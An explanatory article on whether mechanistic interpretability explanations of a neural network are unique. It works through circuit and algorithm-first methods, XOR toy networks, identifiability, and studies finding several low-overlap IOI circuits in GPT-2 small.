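# Non-identifiability of mechanistic explanations for a single neural network

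## What would it mean for a network to have a single mechanistic explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computation. A mechanistic explanation specifies which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what algorithm they carry out. Researchers hope to use such explanations to predict how a network will act on unfamiliar inputs, and to find and correct its errors. Much of this work assumes that each behaviour has one correct explanation. Studies since 2025 have put that assumption in doubt, because contradictory explanations of the same network can pass the same tests. How serious this is depends on what counts as an explanation, a test and a contradiction.

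### The parts of an explanation

A neural network computes its output in steps. Each step multiplies some numbers by learned weights, adds the results, often applies a simple function, and passes the outcome on. A computation graph represents this process, with nodes for the intermediate quantities and edges showing which quantity feeds into which. The network's activations are the values of the nodes on a particular input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers usually work with larger pieces of the graph, called components. A component may be a single neuron, a whole layer or, in the transformer networks behind current language models, an attention head, which moves information from one word position to another.

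Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can read off every weight and activation. They lack a description that a person can understand. A mechanistic explanation is therefore always a simplification, and the question is whether it is faithful to the details.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a much-studied example from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task can be solved by a simple procedure that finds the names, discards any that occurs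 twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

Such an explanation has a "where" and a "what". The "where" is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce the behaviour. The "what" is an algorithm, the simpler, human-readable computation that the circuit is said to carry out, together with a mapping that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the IOI case, part of the mapping is that a certain signal at the second "John" stands for "this name has appeared before". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define the mapping precisely. For each variable of the algorithm, it assigns the activations of some group of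 neurons to one of the variable's possible values, such as 0 or 1. Without a mapping, an algorithm shows only how the task could be done, not how this network does it.

### Starting from the circuit

Méloux and colleagues sort existing methods into two strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The main tool for this is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value, so they replaced activations with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but erases the information about who should receive the drink.

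To test a circuit, one ablates everything outside it and compares what remains with the full network. For a network with a few discrete answers, the circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. For language models researchers more often report faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the formula

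$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is some measure of performance, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 that it recovers nothing. Wang and colleagues used a plainer comparison. Their measure was the margin by which the model favours the correct name, which is 3.56 for GPT-2 small; the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the full performance.

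Faithfulness is less precisely defined than the formula suggests. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers often define it ad hoc, and that some use it to find the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. High faithfulness is also hard to combine with other desirable properties. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, sufficient for the behaviour and necessary for it (meaning that ablating the circuit damages the behaviour) all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

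Once there is a circuit, its activations need an interpretation, which maps them to values in the proposed algorithm. This mapping must be consistent. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and the algorithm has an AND gate at that point. One can either let the network compute the third neuron's activation and then translate it into 0 or 1, or translate the first two activations and apply AND to the results. The mapping is consistent if both procedures always give the same value, at every step of the algorithm.

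### Starting from the algorithm

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then search the activations for a place where the network might be running it. Its central experiment is the interchange intervention: run the network on one input, the base, while giving some activations the values they take on another input, the source. Then do the same to the corresponding variable of the algorithm and see whether the two outputs agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this into a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable $V$ and a set of inputs $X$, it is

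$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \,\in\, X} \mathbb{1}\left[A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on base $b$ when $V$ is set to the value it takes on source $s$, and $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the activations mapped to $V$ are replaced with their values on $s$. The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. When there are too many inputs to test every pair, researchers test a sample of pairs.

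The same 2021 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND, which is True only if both inputs are True. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two. The mapping pairs these variables with the network's two hidden units. The network adds the two units' activations, subtracts 1, and answers True if the result is above zero.

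| Run | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Sum minus 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | False |
| True, True | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| Base (False, True), first unit from source (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 | False |

The network returns the correct output for all four inputs. The last row shows an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, the swap changes the stored first input from False to True. The second input is already True, so the algorithm now returns True, but the network still returns False. For each hidden unit, the network and the algorithm disagree in this way on 3 of the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 13/16, or 81.25%. One small training step then raised it to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary outputs.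 Two networks can thus behave identically even though only one passes as an implementation of the algorithm, which is why the test intervenes on hidden units.

The result of the interchange test also depends on the mapping. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) describes another AND network, whose weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees before adding them up. The network fails the test if each variable is paired with a single hidden unit. The same network passes perfectly if one first rotates the activations back and pairs the variables with the new coordinates. A low IIA may therefore mean only that nobody has tried the right mapping yet.

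Researchers run the same experiment on language models. In the MIB benchmark, the base "17+25=" involves carrying a one and the source "30+47=" does not. If an experimenter has found where the model stores the carry, swapping in those activations from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32. Real models seldom match such predictions perfectly. For Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the best placement of the carry variable that Mueller and colleagues found reached an IIA of 65%.

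### Identifiability

An explanation can pass a test without being the only one that passes. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose we want to know two numbers, $a$ and $b$, but every measurement returns only their sum, plus some noise. If the measurements settle around 5, the numbers might be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, or −10 and 15. More measurements give a more precise estimate of the sum but don't help distinguish these pairs, so the sum is identifiable but $a$ and $b$ are not. All the pairs that add up to 5 form an equivalence class. Choosing among them requires an additional assumption (say, that $b$ is 2) or a different kind of measurement, such as one that returns $a - b$.

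Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote the standard definition from research on causal inference. A quantity $Q$ is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that satisfy them,

$$P(M_1) = P(M_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(M_1) = Q(M_2)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of data that a model implies. In words, models that predict the same data must give the same answer. The definition concerns uniqueness with unlimited data. Maclaren and Nicholson's own argument is that it does not even guarantee a usable estimate from real data, since a tiny error in the data may still produce a large error in the answer.

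For a neural network, the models are candidate explanations and the data are the results of ablations and interchange interventions. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions rule out all others, except those that differ from it only in ways stated to be harmless. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, and it can shrink when the tests improve. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

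*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes non-identifiability from three other ways interpretability results can go wrong. A result may vary with the random seed or the sample of inputs (estimation error), even the best available explanation may fit badly (misspecification), or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about. Larger samples help with estimation error, but not when several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

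### When two explanations conflict

Two different explanations of a network can both be true. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same standards but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An account of how GPT-2 small handles IOI is compatible with an account of how it continues a list of numbers, because they explain different behaviours. "The model discards the repeated name" is also compatible with a longer account of how the model detects the repetition, because they differ in level of detail. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism have such cases in mind, among others, but these cases don't count against uniqueness in the sense used here.

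Some differences between circuits are trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows how easy they are to produce when nothing requires a circuit to be minimal. Adding a variable that has no influence on the output, or rewriting a variable in new coordinates and adjusting the computation to match, gives a formally new circuit that is exactly as faithful as the old one. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 is also trivial, and Méloux and colleagues left it out of their counts. A change of coordinates is harmless as long as nobody attaches a meaning to the individual coordinates, but in the rotated AND network the choice of coordinates determined whether the algorithm was there at all.

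Real conflicts can concern the location, the algorithm or the mapping. Wang and colleagues give a toy example of a conflict over location, in which a network runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and combines their results with OR, so either circuit would suffice. The algorithm can differ even when the task is trivial. Exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", with different intermediate steps. To illustrate conflicts over mapping, Méloux and colleagues list interpretations of a small XOR network that differ on what one neuron computes. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0 and lowest when both are 1. It computes "not both" if the threshold between "0" and "1" is set at −0.003, and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. The interpretations of the other neurons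 then change to fit, so changing the mapping can also change the algorithm.

The toy network with two parallel circuits is a case of overdetermination, where several pathways in one network are each sufficient for the behaviour. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is removed, so testing the rocks one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Ablating single components can miss causes in the same way. Mueller added that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components more often add up, so that each ablation has a measurable effect.

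Underspecification, by contrast, occurs when the evidence is too weak to separate candidates that make different claims. The neuron with two readings seems to be an example, since it has only one set of activations and the consistency test does not determine where to draw the line. Overdetermination is a property of the network and would remain even if the tests were perfect. A single explanation can still be complete if it names both pathways and the OR that joins them. But when faithfulness is the only test, either pathway alone passes as the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full network to keep behaving alike when one ablates the same components in both. If one ablates the first pathway, an explanation that named only that pathway has nothing left, while the network still works through the second. A full check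 must cover every subset of the circuit, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the circuit's size.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation one will accept, for instance by accepting only the smallest. For overdetermination, it recommends testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

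### "The" circuit

Published work rarely raises these issues. Méloux and colleagues reviewed well-known papers on circuits and found none that states uniqueness as an assumption, but many with wording that implies it, such as "the curve circuit", "discover the circuit" and "the circuit responsible for computing this task". The definite article is weak evidence, because authors who have just described a circuit will naturally call it "the circuit". The title of Wang and colleagues' paper refers to "a circuit" for IOI, and the paper also reports a smaller circuit that omits some of the 26 heads and has comparable faithfulness.

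The wording does more harm when an inference depends on it. Joshi and colleagues note that an ablation experiment supports the claim that removing certain components changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not by itself show that the behaviour has no other location. Showing that requires ruling out the alternatives, which is easier in a network small enough that they can all be listed. Méloux and colleagues began with networks of that size.

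## How many explanations pass when every candidate can be checked?

Méloux and colleagues used XOR as their main task. They trained multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, and a computer could go through the candidate explanations one at a time.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test can cover all of them. If several explanations pass such a test, sampling error can't be the reason.

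### Four searches in one network

The paper's main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to choose which ones to keep. Many of these are useless because they disconnect the output from the inputs. Méloux and colleagues ran the candidate circuits on the four input combinations and found 85 that made no errors.

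The interpretation of each of these circuits depends on where one puts the threshold between "0" and "1" for each neuron. A neuron's four activations, put in order, leave up to three gaps where a threshold could go. The neuron that can be read as "neither" or "not both" may therefore have a third reading. If its two middle activations differ, a threshold between them makes it compute the negation of one input. The consistency test discards combinations of thresholds that don't fit together across neighbouring neurons. An average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit survived, which gives about 45,500 explanations across the 85 circuits for a network that computes a simple logical function.

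The other two searches start from the algorithm and use interchange interventions. Four inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source per variable, so running them all is easy. Méloux and colleagues accepted a mapping only if its IIA was 100%, and they counted only minimal mappings, so that adding an unnecessary neuron to a mapping did not produce a new one. They tried two candidate algorithms on the example network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings. More than one algorithm matched the network, and a single algorithm matched it in several places.

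All of these counts are lower bounds. Infinitely many formulas compute XOR, and the algorithm-first search covered two of them. The counts also treat all thresholds within a gap as one.

The counts of 159 and 45,500 are hard to compare because the first search was limited to two algorithms and the second allowed any combination of gates that fit. The smaller count is arguably more worrying, because interchange interventions are a more demanding test than running a circuit on ordinary inputs, and many mappings still passed with a perfect score.

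### Size, training and the number of tasks

Méloux and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes, in case this network was unusual. As the hidden layers widened from 2 neurons to 5, the median number of explanations per network rose as follows.

| Search | Median at width 2 | Median at width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. None had exactly one circuit interpretation.

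The number of passing candidates grows partly because a wider network has far more subsets to choose from. The additional subsets could in principle all have failed, but some passed. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop study that also trained small perceptrons on Boolean tasks, likewise found that larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits.

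Training choices made less difference. Méloux and colleagues varied the loss at which they stopped training and the amount of noise, but neither change eliminated the problem. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a lower loss brings the network's outputs closer to the right answers but reveals little about how the network computes them. The workshop study used two methods meant to influence the computation more directly. An L1 penalty penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero, while orthogonalisation pushes weight vectors to point in unrelated directions. Both encourage sparsity, but the correlation with uniqueness was weak, even though one might expect a sparse network to have fewer redundant pathways.

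When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several Boolean functions at once (up to four), the number of explanations fell, though not to one. This is probably because the same few neurons then have to compute several outputs, which leaves less spare capacity for duplicates.

The toy experiments can't show whether more or fewer explanations would pass for a language model. Language models are far wider than five neurons, which should increase the number, but they also perform far more than four tasks, which should reduce it.

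The result might also be specific to XOR, which has only four inputs, so many unrelated circuits could match the network on all of them. To check, Méloux and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with far more varied inputs. They could not enumerate the circuits in the whole network, so they searched only its final part, and still found 3,209 that passed. This is another lower bound, because the search left out the earlier layers.

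### A disagreement that one swap would settle

Circuits have an average of 535.8 interpretations each, but some of these are much more alike than rival theories would be. Méloux and colleagues list several interpretations of one circuit, two of which are identical except at the output neuron. If A and B are the values of that neuron's two parents in the layer below, it computes NOT A in one interpretation and B AND NOT A in the other.

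These gates agree on three of the four combinations of A and B. They disagree only when A and B are both 0, where NOT A gives 1 and B AND NOT A gives 0. That combination never comes up when the network runs normally. The network returns 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, so if its output is NOT A, then A is 0 exactly when they differ. For B AND NOT A to give the right answer as well, B has to be 1 whenever A is 0.

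Suppose B is 1 when at least one input is 1. The argument also works if B means "not both". The first four rows of the table are the ordinary inputs, and the last row is an interchange intervention.

| Run | A | B | NOT A | B AND NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base (0, 1), B from source (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

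The swap leaves A at 0 and sets B to 0, which is the missing combination. An output of 1 rules out B AND NOT A, while an output of 0 rules out NOT A.

The result depends on how heavily the output neuron weighs B. For example, one network's output neuron could compute 0.9 − A + 0.1B and another's 0.2 − A + 0.8B, with anything above 0.5 counting as 1. Both networks give the correct answer for all four inputs. After the swap, the first gives 0.9, which counts as 1, and the second gives 0.2, which counts as 0. Removing B from the circuit would cause no errors in the first network but would break the second. So the two interpretations differ about something real, and the consistency test leaves the choice between them underspecified only because it uses ordinary inputs.

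Digital circuit designers call a combination of gate inputs that never occurs a "satisfiability don't-care" (*Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution*, 2020). The gate may do anything in that case, so the designer can pick whatever makes the circuit smaller. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, use the same freedom when they learn a logical formula from an incomplete table of inputs and outputs, filling in the unspecified entries so as to keep the formula short. Someone explaining a finished network doesn't have this freedom, because the weights already determine what happens when A and B are both 0, even if no input ever produces that case.

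A rough calculation shows that a large share of the 535.8 interpretations could be of this kind. In the example network, only the three neurons in the second hidden layer and the output neuron have hidden neurons as parents. The neurons in the first hidden layer take the inputs directly, and all four combinations of inputs occur, so they have no missing combinations. Suppose each of the other four neurons has two parents and one combination of parent values that never occurs. Two gates then fit each neuron equally well, so a search that lists every fitting gate would list what is essentially one interpretation 16 times. With two missing combinations per neuron, it would list it 256 times. Neurons with three parents would add even more duplicates, because the four inputs can produce at most four of the eight combinations of parent values.

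Merging interpretations that differ only in this way might therefore reduce the average from hundreds to a handful, but it might not if different thresholds account for most of the variety. The average counts both kinds of difference, so it doesn't measure the number of deep disagreements about how the circuit works. The same is true of the median of 910,000 for the wider networks.

Thresholds can be tested the same way. If we read a neuron as "not both", its activations on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) should all mean the same thing, so swapping one for another should leave the network's answer unchanged. If we read it as "neither", the same should hold for its activations on (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A reading fails if a swap within its group of three changes the answer.

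Interchange interventions can also miss mistakes. IIA compares only the final outputs, so it detects a disagreement about a hidden neuron only if changing that neuron can change the output. For instance, when the output is B AND NOT A and A is 1, the output is 0 whatever B is, so an experimenter could not detect a mistake about B. Circuit designers call this an "observability don't-care" (*Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution*). Finding such mistakes requires measuring the hidden activations as well as the output, or changing A and B at the same time.

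### A disagreement that survives every swap

The 159 mappings show that interchange interventions do not eliminate non-identifiability, but the count doesn't show how the mappings differ. Such differences are easier to see in a hand-built XOR network with three hidden neurons from *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the Méloux study. Neuron h₁ copies the first input, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output neuron returns 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than 1/2.

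In the post, two students interpret this network differently. Alice defines a₁ = h₁ − h₃ ("the first input without the second") and a₂ = h₂ − h₃ ("the second without the first"), and concludes that the output is a₁ OR a₂. Bob defines b₁ = 1 − h₃ ("not both") and b₂ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ("at least one"), and concludes that the output is b₁ AND b₂.

| Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice's a₁, a₂ | Bob's b₁, b₂ | Output |
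|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Each interpretation again has a combination that never occurs, (1, 1) for Alice and (0, 0) for Bob. Interchange interventions can produce these combinations, but they don't rule out either interpretation. In Alice's variables, the output neuron returns 1 when a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1/2. If we run the network on (0, 1) and take a₁ from (1, 0), the sum is 2 and the network returns 1, as OR requires. In Bob's variables, the same neuron returns 1 when b₁ + b₂ is greater than 3/2. If we run the network on (0, 0) and take b₁ from (1, 1), the sum is 0 and the network returns 0, as AND requires. The other swaps also give the required outputs, so both interpretations have an IIA of 100%.

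Unlike the disagreement between NOT A and B AND NOT A, this one involves no untested gate entries. Alice and Bob have both correctly predicted every intervention on their own variables, but they still name different gates and intermediate steps. Their explanations are incompatible under the definition that Méloux and colleagues use.

*Paper Spotlight* concludes from this that whether a true mechanism exists is subjective and depends on which features a person finds useful. That seems too strong. Alice and Bob agree on every weight and activation, and they describe the same weighted sum, h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, split up in two different ways. One could reasonably say that the network contains just a sum and a threshold, with no OR or AND. The example does show that choosing between the two descriptions requires a criterion other than the interchange test.

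The example also shows another way exhaustive counts can be too low. Alice's two variables both depend on h₃, and so do Bob's. A search that gives each variable its own neurons would find neither mapping.

Knowing how the network came about doesn't help either. Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid having to interpret a network after training. Their algorithm first learns a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates, then translates it into a network, and they prove that identifiable neurons or small groups of neurons carry out each gate exactly. This guarantees one correct explanation, but a different one could also pass the tests. Two explanations pass in the hand-built XOR network, even though all its weights are known.

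### When two circuits count as two

The number of circuits also depends on what counts as a separate circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network whose output is its second input, x₂. The network computes this output by combining six nodes with XOR. Node 1 carries x₂, nodes 2 and 3 each carry x₁, nodes 4 and 5 each carry x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 is always 0. Two identical values cancel under XOR, so nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do nodes 4 and 5.

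These nodes have 64 subsets, few enough to check by hand, and the number that qualify as minimal circuits depends on how strictly one defines the term.

| Requirement | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|
| The circuit always gives the same output as the network | 16 |
| In addition, removing any single node breaks it | 8 |
| In addition, no smaller circuit inside it works | 5 |
| No other working circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

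Half of the 16 differ from the other half only by including node 6, which does nothing. The five in the third row are harder to dismiss. One is node 1 alone, which copies x₂. The other four pair a node that carries x₁ with a node that carries x₁ XOR x₂, so the x₁ terms cancel and leave x₂. These are different computations in different places, and all of them always give the right output. Choosing the smallest would leave only node 1, but that doesn't establish whether size is a good reason to believe an explanation.

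The toy network also shows why checking every candidate is worthwhile. A common shortcut, which Hadad and colleagues describe as the basis of many circuit discovery methods, starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time as long as the output stays correct. Here it would remove node 6 and then stop, because removing any one of the other five nodes changes the output. It would report a five-node circuit when one node is enough, and it would not show that alternatives exist.

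The 85 circuits in the XOR network may include redundant ones, because zero circuit error doesn't limit a circuit's size. A circuit and a larger one that contains it can both pass. The workshop study suggests that this is common when the task is easy. It found that task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness, and that on simpler tasks networks collapsed to a single causal pathway accompanied by more and more redundant circuits. In those cases, many circuits can pass even though there is only one mechanism. The count of 159 mappings is less affected because it includes only minimal mappings.

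Researchers can require zero errors in XOR networks, but with graded outputs they must choose how much error to tolerate, and that choice can determine whether a circuit is unique. *ApproxBrain* (2026) studied a model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. With a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest circuit that could reproduce the behaviour was certifiably the only one of its size. With a tolerance of 0.10, there were alternatives with 148 and 149 neurons. One neuron that the smallest circuit needed had a partial substitute. Using the substitute reduced the discrepancy from 0.912 to 0.078, which is within the looser tolerance but not the stricter one.

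A looser tolerance can only add to the circuits that pass. Researchers who study language models have to accept some discrepancy, often a large one, as Wang and colleagues did with their IOI circuit.

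## Do language models contain several circuits for the same task?

A pretrained language model has too many possible circuits to list. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, counting each connection between the input, the attention heads, the MLPs (blocks of ordinary neurons, one per layer) and the output, and any subset of these edges is a possible circuit. Evidence that a language model has several circuits for one task therefore has to come from searches that find a few of them.

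In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed a search to test the assumption that each capability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

### A search that penalises overlap

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, had already turned circuit discovery into an optimisation problem. Their method, DiscoGP, gives each edge $e$ an adjustable score $l_e$. It adds some random noise to the score, converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and keeps the edge if that value is above 0.5. All other edges contribute zero. The model's own weights stay fixed while the method adjusts the scores to minimise a loss. Chen and colleagues added a term to that loss:

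$$F + \lambda_K K + \lambda_S S + \lambda_O O$$

$F$ stands for fidelity, $K$ for completeness, $S$ for sparsity and $O$ for overlap, which is the new term. The $\lambda$s set how much each one counts. The fidelity term is the sum of $-\log p_C(\hat{y} \mid x)$ over the prompts $x$, where $\hat{y}$ is the full model's answer and $p_C$ the probability that the circuit gives it. The completeness term concerns the network without the circuit, and is lowest when what remains rates all the candidate answers equally. The last two terms are

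$$S = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e), \qquad O = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ contains all the edges and $R$ those that the search has already used. Every edge thus has a cost, and a reused edge costs extra.

On IOI, the search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is very small but still twice what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

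Other tasks gave similar results. The last column of the table shows the overlap when the two searches differed only in their random seeds.

| Task | Example, with right and wrong continuation | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap | Overlap, seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "Dustin gave it to": Jason, Dustin | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Gender agreement | "Margaret is describing": herself, himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
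| Number agreement | "Ruth wasn't discussing": herself, themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Determiner and noun, four variants | "This woman sees these": eyes, eye | 96.2–100% | 5.8–7.5% | 19.7–25.9% |
| BLiMP, a grammar benchmark | various | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Python documentation | the next argument's name, an earlier one | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

### How different are these circuits?

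Chen and colleagues argue that several circuits for the same task operate during normal use of the model, unlike backup heads, which become active only after an ablation. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the network set to zero, which shows what the circuit can do alone, not what it does in the intact model.

The completeness results also count against the two circuits being independent pathways. With the first IOI circuit removed, GPT-2 small chose the right name 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. If the second circuit were an independent pathway, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are crucial, or it works only when the edges outside it are switched off.

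The circuits also differ less in their components than in their wiring. Each uses around 70% of the available components, and 64.2% of the components that appear in either circuit appear in both.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times per task. The 20 IOI circuits used 7,382 different edges between them, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. On the other tasks, between 9 and 37 edges appeared in every circuit. The circuits also shared few edges in Pythia-160M, another small language model, although its IOI circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on a shared mechanism.

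The 11 edges that all twenty circuits share could equally be a reason to think that the circuits have a common core. The circuits have over 900 edges on average, and twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. When Chen and colleagues ran the 11 edges alone, they still got over 90% of the IOI prompts right, so the remaining edges together add less than ten percentage points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that these extra edges may partly be noise. If so, the low overlap mostly shows that extra edges can be added to a small core in many ways.

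### Sensitivity to arbitrary choices

Existing search methods produce different circuits even without an overlap penalty. ACDC, one of the best known, works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. By default, it visits the heads within a layer in order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled only this order, the circuits for IOI averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in common.

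Another method, EAP, uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance and keeps the highest-ranked edges. It has no random element. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, which leaves the task the same, and got different circuits. The more edges they kept, the less the circuits overlapped. These circuits also performed relatively poorly, so the differences may reflect EAP's limitations more than GPT-2's structure.

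The most informative comparison uses Edge Pruning, which resembles DiscoGP but replaces the removed edges with activations from other inputs, or with averages, rather than zeros. The original version searches for a circuit that matches the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. The two least similar IOI circuits it found this way had an overlap of 0.340. When Chen and colleagues trained it to match only the task answer, the minimum overlap fell to 0.064. On the Python task, it fell from 0.344 to 0.109.

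Chen and colleagues think the original objective makes the method look more stable than it is, because it keeps edges that have nothing to do with the task. Yu and colleagues had similarly argued that a circuit for one task should be free to differ from the model in other respects. Whether those edges belong in the circuit depends on what one wants to explain. Wang and colleagues report that, on IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so about half the probability goes to other tokens. An explanation of how the model continues these sentences should arguably cover those tokens too. A choice between two names also provides at most one bit of information per prompt, which is little for telling circuits apart.

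### A three-edge circuit and a head that works against the answer

Chen and colleagues searched the subsets of the 11-edge core for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They found one with three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and from that head to the output. This circuit alone chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. They then removed only these three edges from the full model.

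| Edges removed from GPT-2 small | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude from this that no single edge is indispensable. But the three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them cuts it. Since accuracy barely drops when that happens, the model can't depend on the chain as a whole. Removing a second edge should then make no difference, yet accuracy collapses. The damage must come through other routes that the same edges feed. For example, the output of the first MLP also depends on the first edge and goes to every later layer. Accuracy may also understate the damage from the first removal, because it changes only when the wrong name scores higher than the right one.

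The damaged model's accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% that guessing would give. It ranks the wrong name above the correct one on more than two thirds of the prompts.

The collapse may also explain why the larger circuits did well on completeness. If removing two of these edges ruins the model's performance, any circuit that contains them will probably pass the completeness test, whatever its other edges do.

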